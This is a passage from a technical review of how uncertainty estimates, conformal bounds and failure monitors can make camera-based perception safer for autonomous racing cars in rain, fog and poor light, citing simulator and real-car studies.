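where the brackets mean rounding up. The largest error on the next lap will then be no bigger than this one with a probability of at least 1 − α. The reason is that, if all the laps are alike, the next lap's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. For a 95% guarantee, α is 0.05 and 19 laps are just enough, with the largest of the 19 errors as the bound. A 99% guarantee takes 99 laps.

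The guarantee makes no assumption about the network, so it holds even if the network is overconfident. It does assume that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Errors from frames within one lap are not exchangeable because neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the example uses one number per lap.

The basic guarantee is also an average over all conditions. For example, a bound on a cone's position might hold for 99% of dry frames but only 50% of wet ones. If 18% of the frames are wet, the bound holds for about 90% of all frames, so it would meet a 90% guarantee but be of little use in the rain.

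A controller can use such bounds to rule out risky commands. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) compute a set of estimates that contains the true state with a chosen probability, and use it to restrict the actions a vehicle may take. Their example is a system that guides aircraft on taxiways. On a racing car, if the set contained both "left-medium" and "left-hard", the controller would allow only speeds that are safe for the hard bend.

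Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold. To avoid the problem of similar frames, they take only one moment from each calibration run, the first at which the perception error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. If N runs contain such a failure, the probability of missing one in use is at most

δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

where δ is the risk the team chooses. TV, the total variation distance, is a number from 0 to 1 for how much the failures in use differ from those in calibration. With δ at 5%, 99 recorded failures and no difference in conditions, the bound is 6%. With fewer than 20 recorded failures, the monitor can meet a 5% target only by raising an alarm every time, so a team has to make its perception fail on purpose, in a safe place, before it can use the method.

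The bound covers missed failures but not false alarms. It holds even if the uncertainty score is unrelated to the errors, but with δ at 5%, the procedure would then raise an alarm on roughly 95% of good frames as well as bad ones. If a network is confident when it is wrong, the guarantee therefore still holds, but the monitor is useless for racing.

### Dry calibration, wet race

A change of weather breaks the assumption that calibration laps and race laps are alike, and the TV term in the formula from Sinha and colleagues grows. When the term is 0.3, the bound rises from 6% to 36%, and when it is near 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound this term tightly without further assumptions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in road visibility among the shifts that can void a safety guarantee. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on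 Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested four conformal methods on shifted collections of photographs and found that even small shifts broke the guarantee.

The safeguard can also cause a shift, because a car that slows for uncertain frames sees cones from different distances and angles than it did on the calibration laps. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a controller's safety margins changes both the vehicle's behavior and the future errors. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by collecting the calibration runs with the same controller and a supervisor that knows the true error.

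Weighted conformal prediction, listed in *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), is one of several adjustments for shift. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the conditions in use, but it can only reweight examples the team has recorded. If only five of a team's laps were wet, those five support a guarantee of at most 5/6, or 83%, for the next wet lap.

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the distribution shift stays below a chosen limit and raises the bound to allow for it. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, suggests using it for the gap between simulators and reality. If the limit is a total variation distance of 0.05, a team that wants 90% coverage calibrates for 95%. If the shift could be as large as 0.10, the team would have to calibrate for 100%, and no finite number of laps is enough for that. A change from sunshine to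 heavy rain probably causes a shift well above 0.10.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound during the drive. After each check, it updates the error rate it aims for:

αₙₑₓₜ = αₙₒw + g(α − m)

Here m is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and g sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.1 and g at 0.01, each failure lowers the rate by 0.009. After about 11 failures in a row, the rate reaches zero and the bound becomes as wide as possible. At ten checks a second, a car at 14 m/s covers about 15 m in that time. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this method in a safety controller for systems with unknown motion noise. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives the current bound to the control policy, so the robot can act differently as the bound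 rises.

The update needs the true error, which a racing car can estimate when it passes a cone by measuring the cone's position at close range and comparing it with the estimate it made from 20 m away. At 14 m/s, this check comes more than a second after the estimate. The guarantee also concerns the long-run average, so it offers little protection at the first wet bend.

### When a confident mistake raises no alarm

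The main objection to all of these safeguards is that they don't respond to a confident mistake, so the car keeps its speed. Manchingal and colleagues saw such overconfidence while training their bend classifiers. With only a few labelled images of each bend, an ordinary network was right about 40% of the time, yet its entropy was below 0.5 on a scale that runs to 2.81 bits. The random-set network started with an entropy of about 2.5 while it was still mostly wrong, so the choice of network matters. But these results come from early training on familiar kinds of image, and a fully trained network in the rain may behave differently.

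One option is to compare the camera with a sensor that fails for different reasons, such as a lidar. The comparison is less useful when the same cause affects both sensors. In the RainSense recordings, heavy rain affected the camera and lidar but not the radar. Radar would therefore be a more independent check in rain, but a radar that can detect a car may not detect a small plastic cone, and it cannot tell blue from yellow.

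Another option is to check whether the image is unusual. Software can measure brightness, sharpness and the share of saturated pixels, or compare the network's internal values for the image with those for its training images. Such a check can flag a dark frame even if the classifier reports 99% confidence. However, it can also raise false alarms and miss real errors. A new advertising board might trigger it on every lap, while a water drop on the lens that hides one important cone might not, because the drop hardly changes the image as a whole.

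Physical plausibility checks compare the network's output with what a car and a track can do. For example, Trisovic and colleagues reject frames that don't match the map. This works only while the map is right. If the first frames were wrong, the map would be too, and the software would reject the good frames that follow. The researchers suggest discarding the map if no update succeeds for a long time.

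A gyroscope offers another check, because the curvature of the car's path equals its rate of turn divided by its speed. A car that turns at 0.5 radians per second at 10 m/s is on a bend of 20 m radius, so a classifier that reports a straight is probably wrong. But if the car drives straight on because of the classifier's error, the gyroscope reading will match the error. The check works better when something else, such as the cone map, controls the steering.

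*HALO* (2025) takes a broader approach to a full-size racing car. Using recordings from the Indy Autonomous Challenge, it analyses how each software module can fail and proposes monitors for the data, the modules and the car's behaviour. A camera with a wet lens can still deliver complete frames on time, so the data and module monitors would probably miss the problem, and the behaviour monitors would have to catch its effect on the car.

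A team can run several of these checks together and slow the car if any one of them raises an alarm, but the false alarms add up. Three independent checks with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would produce about 24 false alarms on an 80-second lap, compared with eight for a single check. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut that to about one false alarm every four laps, but the car would no longer slow for failures that only one check can detect.

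## Closed-loop tests in simulators

In a simulator the camera network drives the car, so a small steering error can cancel out or grow until the car leaves the track. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) cites studies in which a network's average steering error on stored images poorly predicted how well it drove. A simulator also lets a team drive the same lap in sunshine, rain and fog, with and without a safeguard, and count the crashes.

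Testing whether a safeguard reduces crashes takes many laps. If it cuts the share of wet laps that end in a crash from 10% to 5%, a team needs about 430 laps with the safeguard and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A few computers can easily simulate that many laps, but a student team could not run them with a real car.

Simulated laps are not always identical. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports that five runs of one CARLA scenario produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, despite using the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the random choices. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine's results diverged. A count of first crashes should therefore be more repeatable than a score for the whole run. Researchers usually average results to reduce the remaining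 noise. For example, *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) trains each version of its driver from three random starting points and evaluates each trained model nine times.

### SelfOracle: an alarm for unfamiliar images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of a warning system in changing weather. The system, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. It uses no information from inside the driving network. The team trained the autoencoder only on normal driving, so it should rebuild a sunny track well and a rainy track at night badly. The warning signal is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, which SelfOracle averages over the last few frames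 so that one odd frame does not set off the alarm.

To choose a threshold, the team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. In the published example, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 1% of normal images would put the threshold at about 0.065, and accepting 5% would lower it to about 0.056.

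The tests used a driving simulator from the online school Udacity, in which a network steers a car round a circuit at up to 30 mph (48 km/h). Three steering networks each drove two laps of three circuits under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition was the sunny weather of the training images. The others were a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The brightness and the intensity of the weather rose and fell over 60 seconds, so a car met the same bend in different conditions. When a car crashed or left the track, the simulator put it back on the road.

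The team then divided the recorded frames into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. At full speed, the car covers about 54 m in four seconds. The table shows results for the variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions.

| False-alarm rate the team aimed for | Failures predicted | False alarms in altered conditions | False alarms in normal conditions | Alarms followed by a failure |
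|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but its results table lists 4.6% for the setting that gives 77%. In sunshine, a false-alarm rate of 4.6% of windows means roughly one false alarm per 80-second lap. The stricter setting would produce about one every twenty laps, but it misses 44% of the failures.

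SelfOracle gave warnings up to six seconds before a failure, and its score hardly fell as the required warning time grew. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues advise caution about this result because the circuits contained unfamiliar weather throughout. A rainy image looks unfamiliar long before the bend where the car goes off, so a long warning does not mean that SelfOracle predicted the failure. The low share of alarms followed by a failure fits this explanation. For a race team, an alarm triggered by heavy rain may still be a reason to slow down, but it would slow the car on every lap of a wet race.

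The choice of threshold mattered as much as the signal. Across all possible thresholds, a version based on a network with memory separated dangerous windows from normal ones about as well as the best autoencoder. But with the threshold from the 5% setting, it predicted only 10% of the failures. It never raised a false alarm in normal conditions, so its threshold was far too high.

### Dropout and ensembles on the same simulator

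Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether the driving network's own uncertainty gives a better warning. Because the network, DAVE-2, outputs a steering angle instead of a class, they measured uncertainty by the variance of several predicted angles rather than by entropy. They obtained these predictions with Monte Carlo dropout or a deep ensemble.

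They trained the networks on more than 32,000 sunny images and tried many settings. Networks with a dropout rate above 40% could not complete a lap. Three sets of recorded simulations supplied 265 failures:

- 21 laps in extreme conditions, including night combined with rain, snow or fog.
- 30 laps in milder weather, ten each of rain, fog and snow.
- Laps in sunshine by networks with deliberately introduced training faults.

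The table averages results over these sets and over predictions made one, two and three seconds before the failure. ThirdEye is an older method that uses maps showing which parts of the image influenced the network.

| Method | Alarms that were right | Failures predicted | F₃ score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 | 17.7 ms |
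| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | about 105 times the ensemble's |

Deep ensembles performed best. The times, measured on an ordinary desktop processor, support the earlier suspicion that an ensemble does not need seconds per image. DAVE-2 is a small network, though, and five copies of a modern cone detector would take longer.

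The F₃ score combines the share of alarms that were right, P, with the share of failures predicted, R:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

It treats a missed failure as much worse than a false alarm, which makes sense on a public road, but on a race track false alarms lose time. The more common F₁ score, 2PR / (P + R), weights the two equally. For the averages in the table, F₁ is about 85 for the five-network ensemble, 68 for SelfOracle and 53 for Monte Carlo dropout, so the near tie between dropout and SelfOracle depends on the scoring rule.

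Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles beat the older methods under all conditions, but their table supports this only for the 50-network version. In the extreme conditions, SelfOracle scored 92 and the five-network ensemble 87. SelfOracle's alarms were correct 72% of the time, and the ensemble's 42%. SelfOracle did badly on the networks with training faults, as expected, because it checks only the images, which were normal. A racing team worried mainly about night and heavy rain might prefer SelfOracle to a small ensemble.

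These scores fall when the warning must come earlier. In the milder weather, the five-network ensemble predicted every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. At 30 mph, the car travels 13 m in one second. It needs about 19 m to stop, given the 0.3 s reaction time and 6 m/s² wet braking rate assumed earlier, so a one-second warning is too short for a full stop.

The false-alarm figures are harder to interpret because Grewal and colleagues write in one place that they counted false alarms on normal sunny runs, and in another that they measured the share of correct alarms in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came only from sunny runs, the scores leave out unnecessary alarms raised in rain the car could have handled. The test data also included only three sunny simulations, one per set. That is too few to verify the strictest thresholds, which allow one false alarm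 in thousands of windows.

### Later work on prediction

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses prediction to find failures before a car is in use. Its tool, Foresee, forecasts a simulated car's next positions, picks out near misses, and tries small variations of each one. In CARLA, it exposed 129% more failures than a random search and 38% more than an existing failure predictor. A racing team could use the same approach to search for combinations of fog, bend and speed that make its detector fail.

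Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal values. For a network that draws a map of the lanes, a monitor that used internal values reached an AUROC of 0.780 at predicting large map errors, while one that used only the finished map reached 0.825. For a path planner, the AUROC was 0.868 with internal values and 0.924 with only the car's motion, its route command and the planned path. A team may therefore get a useful alarm without modifying its network, though the comparison covers two road-driving networks, not a cone detector.

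All these studies used the alarm only to label data, and none connected it to the brakes. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues scored SelfOracle on recorded frames, and Grewal and colleagues left automatic recovery to future work. If the alarm had slowed the car, it would have reached the next bend later and at a lower speed, which would have prevented some failures but might have caused others. A prediction score cannot show which effect would be larger. Sinha and colleagues' guarantee for their fallback plans also requires that the monitor miss no perception fault before the switch, and none of the predictors tested on the Udacity simulator met that standard in every condition.

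### Correcting perception while the car drives

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, by Miao, Darir and Mitra, changes how the car drives. In CARLA, a simulated car with the dynamics of a Tesla Model 3 followed another car along a lane. The YOLOv8n network detected the car ahead, and the LaneNet network detected the lane. Together with a depth camera, they measured the distance to the car ahead, the sideways distance from the lane's centre, and the angle between the following car and the lane.

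The method replaces each measurement with a cautious version. Before the tests, a safe controller drove for three hours in 20 kinds of weather while the researchers recorded about 5,000 pairs of measurements and true values from the simulator. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian network to estimate the true state that might have produced a given measurement. The network's estimate varies slightly each time it runs, so running it many times gives a set of possible states.

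During the drive, the software picks the most dangerous state in that set and passes it to the controller as if it were the truth. It ignores states from which the controller could not keep the car safe anyway. It measures danger by how close each quantity is to its limit:

J = max( 0.2 / |θ − π/2| , 0.4 / |d − L/2| , 0.4 / |s − W| )

Here θ is the angle to the lane, d the distance from the lane's centre, L the lane's width, s the distance to the car ahead and W the length of a car. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide and the camera places the car 0.3 m off centre, but the possible states range from 0.1 to 0.9 m. The danger from the lane edge is 0.4/1.45, or 0.28, at 0.3 m and 0.4/0.85, or 0.47, at 0.9 m, so the controller steers as if the car were 0.9 m off centre. Like the controller of Trisovic and colleagues, the method uses no alarm or threshold. Their controller plans for several versions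 of the road at once, whereas Miao and colleagues plan for only the worst one.

The team varied the weather between runs but not during them. It used clear weather and five mixtures of rain and fog, from heavy to lighter. Combining these six conditions with three road shapes and three steering controllers, adapted from entries in a racing competition, made 54 scenarios. The car finished all 54 safely when it used perfect measurements from the simulator. When it used the camera networks, it finished only the nine clear runs, and in the other 45 it left its lane or hit the car ahead.

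The correction made 33 of the 45 failed runs (73%) safe and did not spoil any of the clear ones. The result depended heavily on the controller.

| Steering controller | Runs in rain or fog | Safe without correction | Safe with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Stanley, which corrects angle and sideways error | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 0 | 15 |

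The effect of weather was less consistent. From the heaviest weather mixture to the lightest, the correction saved 5, 8, 5, 6 and 9 out of nine runs each. Miao and colleagues trace all 12 remaining failures to moments when the set of possible states did not include the true one. On data not used in training, the set included the true state 91.2% of the time. But the controller also affects which states the car gets into, so a cautious perception layer cannot be judged separately from the controller.

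The researchers searched for five settings in which perception failed, so every uncorrected run in rain or fog was unsafe, and the 73% does not estimate how the method would do in ordinary bad weather. They also report one outcome for each scenario. The simulator's results can vary between identical runs, so a few of these outcomes might change on repetition.

The 33 rescued runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, and the published figures for the nine clear runs average almost the same, 2.6%. That delay is small for a road car, but it would add about two seconds to an 80-second lap, dry or wet. A safeguard that acts only when uncertainty is high would avoid much of it if its alarm were good enough.

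The method's safety proof assumes that any command that keeps the car safe in a more dangerous state also keeps it safe in a less dangerous one. This is reasonable for braking behind another car, but it fails for steering when the car might be on either side of the centre, which matters on a narrow track. If the possible positions run from 0.9 m left to 1.0 m right, the software assumes 1.0 m right and steers left. A car that is really 0.9 m to the left then heads for the nearer edge. The tests show that the method can work despite this, but the car should probably slow down instead of choosing a side when its possible positions span both.

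Any test that lets uncertainty change how the car drives must prevent the car from staying safe by standing still. The learning task in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) does this with a penalty. The simulated driver has to cover 150 m behind two cars that brake from time to time. It earns 100 points for finishing and loses 50 for a collision or for moving less than 3 m in its first 500 time steps. In a race, lap time similarly discourages standing still.

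### Racing simulations change the weather or the grip

No published study appears to have simulated a race in which rain, fog or light changes during a lap and reported both crashes and lap times. The SelfOracle simulations changed the weather mid-lap and counted crashes, but the car was not racing and nobody compared lap times.

The best racing measurements concern grip. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a simulated driver by trial and error while randomly varying tyre friction. It reports lap times, the percentage of laps with crashes, and off-track error, which is the distance outside the track multiplied by the time spent there, in metre-seconds. As the variation in friction grew, off-track error fell but laps became slower, so the researchers chose a modest amount of variation as a compromise. A perception safeguard needs a similar curve, showing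 how off-track error and lap time change with the alarm threshold.

*LLA-MPC* (2025) simulates a sudden 40% loss of track friction after the first lap, as might happen in a local shower. The paper's controller adapts, while an earlier one, which learns gradually, runs off the track. The test doesn't involve cameras, so it covers the effect of a wet surface on grip but not the effect of water on the lens.

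Video games offer better graphics. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) tests a camera-based driver over 500 laps in each of three scenarios modelled on Monza, Tokyo and Spa. Each scenario has its own track, car, time of day and weather, so differences in lap time between them cannot be attributed to the weather. *A Simulation Benchmark for Autonomous Racing with Large-Scale Human Data* (2024) builds on Assetto Corsa, a simulator that professional drivers use for practice and that can reproduce different weather, opponents and tyre wear. It could be a good base for the missing experiment, in which researchers would keep the track and car the same, put the camera network in control, change the weather at a fixed point of the lap, and record crashes and lap times with the safeguard on and off.

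### Rain that leaves the road dry

Weather settings in CARLA are purely visual and do not affect the physics, according to the simulator's documentation page *1st. World and client*. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024), which tested the driver-assistance software Openpilot in simulated rain, fog and darkness, likewise notes that these conditions affected only perception. The limitation also applies to student racing, since *Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* develops a Formula Student car in the same simulator.

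A simulator that adds rain without reducing grip makes a late correction look safer than it would be on a wet road. From 14 m/s, a car needs about 10 m to stop when braking at 10 m/s² and about 16 m at 6 m/s². If a safeguard stops the car with 3 m to spare on full grip, the car would crash on a wet track. Miao and colleagues do not describe any loss of grip in their simulated rain, so some of their 33 rescued runs might fail on a wet road.

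Wet driving also differs from dry driving in more than speed. The professional racing drivers interviewed for *Accelerating Autonomy* (2024) cut their steering, braking and throttle inputs by 30 to 50% at first in the wet, then search for grip again. They change their line from lap to lap and avoid the rubber left on the usual racing line, which becomes slippery when wet. To test whether a safeguard copes with these conditions, a simulator would need a wet surface whose grip varies across the track. Lowering tyre friction by 40% whenever the rain starts would be a first step, and a large improvement on leaving it unchanged.

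Simulated rain can also make a backup sensor look better than it is. According to CARLA's descriptions of its weather settings, as reproduced by Scenic, a programming language for writing driving scenarios, rain and puddles affect only the ordinary colour camera. A car that switches from camera to lidar therefore switches to a sensor that the simulated rain does not affect, whereas real heavy rain also weakens lidar returns. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* checks artificial rain by counting the lidar points that return from dummy targets and measuring how strongly they reflect. It uses reference recordings of targets 20 m and 40 m away in real rain. CARLA's rain would fail this check because it leaves the lidar signal unchanged.

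In *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026), a driving network trained on ordinary images finished 52.4% of its routes in heavy fog in the CARLA simulator. With a module that adds thermal information to the image, it finished 96.5%. In an unfamiliar town, the module raised the share from 48.2% to 93.8%. The paper leaves tests with real, calibrated thermal sensors to future work.

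The Udacity simulator renders rain, snow and fog as clouds of particles, with up to 10,000 new ones a second for heavy rain. These particles may not fade a distant cone the way real fog does, and the simulated rain doesn't put drops on the camera lens. A team can add the drops to the camera feed with a tool like the one by Fursa and colleagues.

Glare is harder to imitate. Game engines usually draw it as a glow or flare on top of the finished picture, but real glare depends on the dirt and water on the lens and on how the camera's exposure reacts. In the sensitivity study by Vassilev and colleagues, the sun was below the horizon in the simulated "severe glare". Spray is missing too. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the car follows another through heavy rain, but the paper mentions no spray from the car in front.

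Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella measured the gap between a simulator and a real vehicle by driving a 1:16-scale model car and a simulated copy of it with the same three steering networks that SelfOracle had monitored. The predicted steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths and the networks' uncertainty differed noticeably. Part of the difference in uncertainty may be due to the number of dropout passes per image, which was 64 for the simulated car and 16 for the real one. Either way, an alarm threshold set in the simulator may be wrong for the real car.

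Stocco and colleagues also compared failures, running 642 simulations in which they corrupted the camera images or altered them deliberately to fool the network. Corrupted images caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the real model car than in the simulator, but the deliberate attacks worked better in the simulator. If weather behaves like the corruptions, simulated crash counts in rain and fog will probably be too low. The team could still halve the number of tests on the physical car by using the simulator's uncertainty readings to pick the most promising cases.

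## Tests on real cars

Researchers first built small vehicles that switch to cautious driving when their networks receive unfamiliar images. Several years later, researchers did the same with a full-size racing car for the first time. Tests of the small vehicles used unfamiliar places, unknown obstacles and faulty sensors, while tests of the racing car used misplaced cones. None of the tests included rain, fog or failing light.

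### A fast network with a cautious default

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) let a vision-guided robot use a deep network's predictions only in places that resembled the network's training images. An autoencoder, the kind of network SelfOracle uses, flagged unfamiliar images, and the robot then switched to a safe default behaviour. In familiar kinds of places, it travelled 50% faster than with the default alone.

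Richter and Roy chose an autoencoder because they doubted that ensembles and dropout estimate uncertainty well on inputs very different from the training data. Later simulator tests by Grewal and colleagues partly support this doubt, but only in the most extreme weather.

The time saved depends on how much of the route is familiar. If half the distance is familiar and the robot covers it at 1.5 times the default speed, the whole route takes 83% of the default time. If nothing is familiar, the robot takes as long as it would have without the network. This works well for a robot exploring a building, but a racing car in a wet race might meet unfamiliar images on every lap and drive the whole race at its default speed. A racing team would therefore need a fast default speed as well as a good way to detect unfamiliar images.

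An earlier planner by Richter and Vega-Brown exceeded 8 m/s (29 km/h) in cluttered indoor spaces that were new to the robot. That is about the top speed of the car in the British student event. In familiar kinds of environment, it was 80% faster than a planner that had to guarantee safety. The 50% and 80% gains were measured against different baselines, so they do not show which method was better.

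### Handing over to an expert controller in simulation

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked with AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale car with cameras, GPS and its own graphics card. The group's first driving test, in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018), took place only in the AutoRally simulator. A network was trained to turn the left camera's image into a steering angle while the car drove at 5 m/s. It learned by copying an expert controller that used the car's exact position and motion instead of images.

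Monte Carlo dropout supplied the epistemic part of the network's uncertainty. A second output supplied the aleatoric part, through a training loss of

loss = (u* − u)² / σ² + log σ²

where u* is the expert's steering, u is the network's steering and σ² is the variance the network predicts. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the square of that error. The network therefore learns to predict how large its errors usually are on each kind of image. It learns this from the training images alone, so a team has no reason to trust that output on a wet lens.

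When total uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert controller took over. Lee and colleagues used software to search for the threshold. Because the expert drives better than the network, a search that rewarded only good driving would set the threshold at zero and never use the network. So they gave each run one point for every time step on which the network steered, plus as many points as the run had steps if it ended successfully. For example, if an unknown obstacle appears at the start of a 100-step run, a handover after 5 steps and a safe finish score 105, while a handover after 40 steps and a safe finish score 140. If the threshold never triggers and the car crashes, the run scores at most 100. The search drew random thresholds from a bell curve, kept the best, centred a new curve on them and repeated the process.

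With the tuned threshold, the simulated car handed over in time for the expert to avoid the obstacle, but Lee and colleagues found that uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". Their scoring also favours the latest handover that still succeeds, so a threshold tuned with it leaves little room for delays the simulator omits. At 5 m/s, a car would travel another 1.4 m during the 277 ms delay measured on the Oxford Brookes car.

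They also tried the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, adding unfamiliar objects to its camera images. Uncertainty grew with the size of the object and was extremely sensitive to its colour, so they converted the images to greyscale. A cone detector could not use this fix because it needs colour.

### Choosing among GPS and two cameras

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2018) used the real one-fifth-scale car and three steering networks in *Ensemble Bayesian Decision Making with Redundant Deep Perceptual Control Policies*. One network worked from the car's GPS-based position and motion, one from the left camera and one from the right. All three learned from 100 laps of an oval track, driven in one direction by an expert controller at a target speed of 5 m/s.

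Twenty times a second, the car's computer ran each network ten times with dropout and calculated the variance of its steering:

σ² = (1/K) Σ uₖ² − ((1/K) Σ uₖ)² + (1/K) Σ sₖ²

Here K is 10, uₖ is the steering from pass k and sₖ² is the variance that pass predicts. The terms in u measure how much the passes disagree, which is the epistemic part, and the term in s is the aleatoric part. If five passes give 0.1, five give 0.3, and each predicts a variance of 0.002, the total is 0.05 − 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.012. The car then followed the network with the lowest total. Lee and colleagues did not average the three commands because, if one network steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, the average command would send the car straight into it.

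The tests used artificial noise to imitate sensor faults. The GPS noise replaced the car's position with one outside the track, as happens when a signal jumps. The camera noise added rows of grey bars across the image. With clean sensors, each network on its own drove until the batteries ran out. When noise was added after four normal laps, each crashed almost at once in all ten repeats.

The car completed three runs of 17 laps without a crash using all three networks, although the researchers frequently added noise during some laps. The table shows how often the car followed each network.

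| Laps | Noise | GPS network | Left camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, 7–8, 11–12 | None | 73.4% | 13.9% | 12.7% |
| 5–6 | GPS | 22.7% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| 9–10 | Left camera | 72.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| 13–14 | Both cameras | 83.6% | 8.1% | 8.3% |

The laps with noisy GPS gave the strongest result. When the noise began, the GPS network's uncertainty rose by orders of magnitude, and the car steered mostly by camera until the noise stopped. The GPS network still steered 22.7% of the time because the noise was intermittent.

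The camera laps were an easier test because the car was already following GPS nearly three quarters of the time. Noise that made the car crash every time a camera network drove alone only doubled that network's uncertainty. The car would probably also have finished all 51 laps with a simpler rule of following GPS unless the position jumped. Only 18 of those laps included noise, and none of them ended in a crash. If laps were independent, that result would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a crash rate of up to 15% per noisy lap.

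This design could cope with rain on both lenses, because rain hardly affects GPS. But the GPS network worked only because it had learned one oval over 100 laps. On an unknown student circuit, a GPS position does not show where the next bend goes. Choosing the network with the lowest variance also favours the one with the simplest input. Lee and colleagues attribute the GPS network's low variance to its input of only seven numbers, so low variance does not show that the network is the most accurate.

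### Noticing an obstacle ten metres away

In the simulator study, the whole-image network's uncertainty rose only when the car was nearly touching the obstacle. A distant object covers very few of the 8,192 pixels in a 64 × 128 image. In *Perceptual Attention-based Predictive Control*, Lee, Zakharov and colleagues (2019) focused the car's perception on the part of the image showing where it was about to drive.

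The software predicts the car's path as a smooth curve across the image and picks four points along it. It cuts a 32 × 32 pixel window around the farthest point and three larger windows that take in more of the path, then shrinks the larger ones to 32 × 32. This keeps the far end of the path in full detail, and a distant object fills a share of its window eight times as large as its share of the whole image. A second network computes steering from the four windows 20 times a second, using 25 dropout passes each time.

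The researchers set the alarm threshold at 3 to 10 times the highest variance in normal driving, and the car made an emergency stop when variance exceeded that threshold. They used only epistemic uncertainty because it rose sharply when an unknown object appeared, whereas aleatoric uncertainty barely changed.

The real-car test used three unfamiliar obstacles placed in the car's way, with ten trials per obstacle for each network. With the older network, the alarm came on average 0.3 to 0.7 m from the obstacle, and for every obstacle at least one alarm came at 0 m. With the new network, the averages were 10 to 13 m and the shortest distance was 6.2 m. (For one obstacle the published minimum is slightly above the average, so one of those two figures must be wrong.) By the earlier stopping formula, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 6.2 m from about 7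 m/s, but within 0.7 m only from about 1.6 m/s.

The new network also missed a detergent container on the real track and a beer can in the simulator, even though the smallest window contained both. Lee and colleagues suspect that these objects looked too much like the training images. As the car got closer, the smallest window moved past each object, so the network could not detect it later.

The windows leave out sky, trees and buildings, so on a racing car they should reduce false alarms from changes such as a new advertising board beside the track. But the network that places them does not estimate its own uncertainty, and if a wet lens shifted its predicted path, the windows would cover the wrong part of the track. Lee and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for normal laps, and a change of light between the training laps and the test could raise the variance even with no obstacle present.

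### Seven labels for the road ahead

Manchingal and colleagues used uncertainty in the speed control of the full-size Oxford Brookes car. They measured it as the entropy of the car's seven-class bend classifier. "Easy" bends deviate from the car's direction by 15 to 35 degrees and "medium" bends by 35 to 60 degrees.

The team sampled recordings from Silverstone and university test sites at five frames a second and labelled 919 of the images with the seven classes. It used 735 for training, including 147 for validation, and kept 184 for testing. Another 268 images have no clear class because they show cones placed at random, fallen cones, or layouts where the cones form a junction or an ambiguous curve. The team used these only to test whether entropy rises.

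The comparison again included a random-set network (RS-NN), a Laplace-bridge Bayesian network (LB-BNN) and an ordinary CNN. The team also repeated the test with the three left-hand classes merged into one and the three right-hand classes merged into another.

| Network | Correct, seven classes | Test images correct | Correct, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-NN | 75.5% | 139 of 184 | 87.5% |
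| CNN | 67.9% | 125 of 184 | 81.1% |
| LB-BNN | 56.5% | 104 of 184 | 82.6% |

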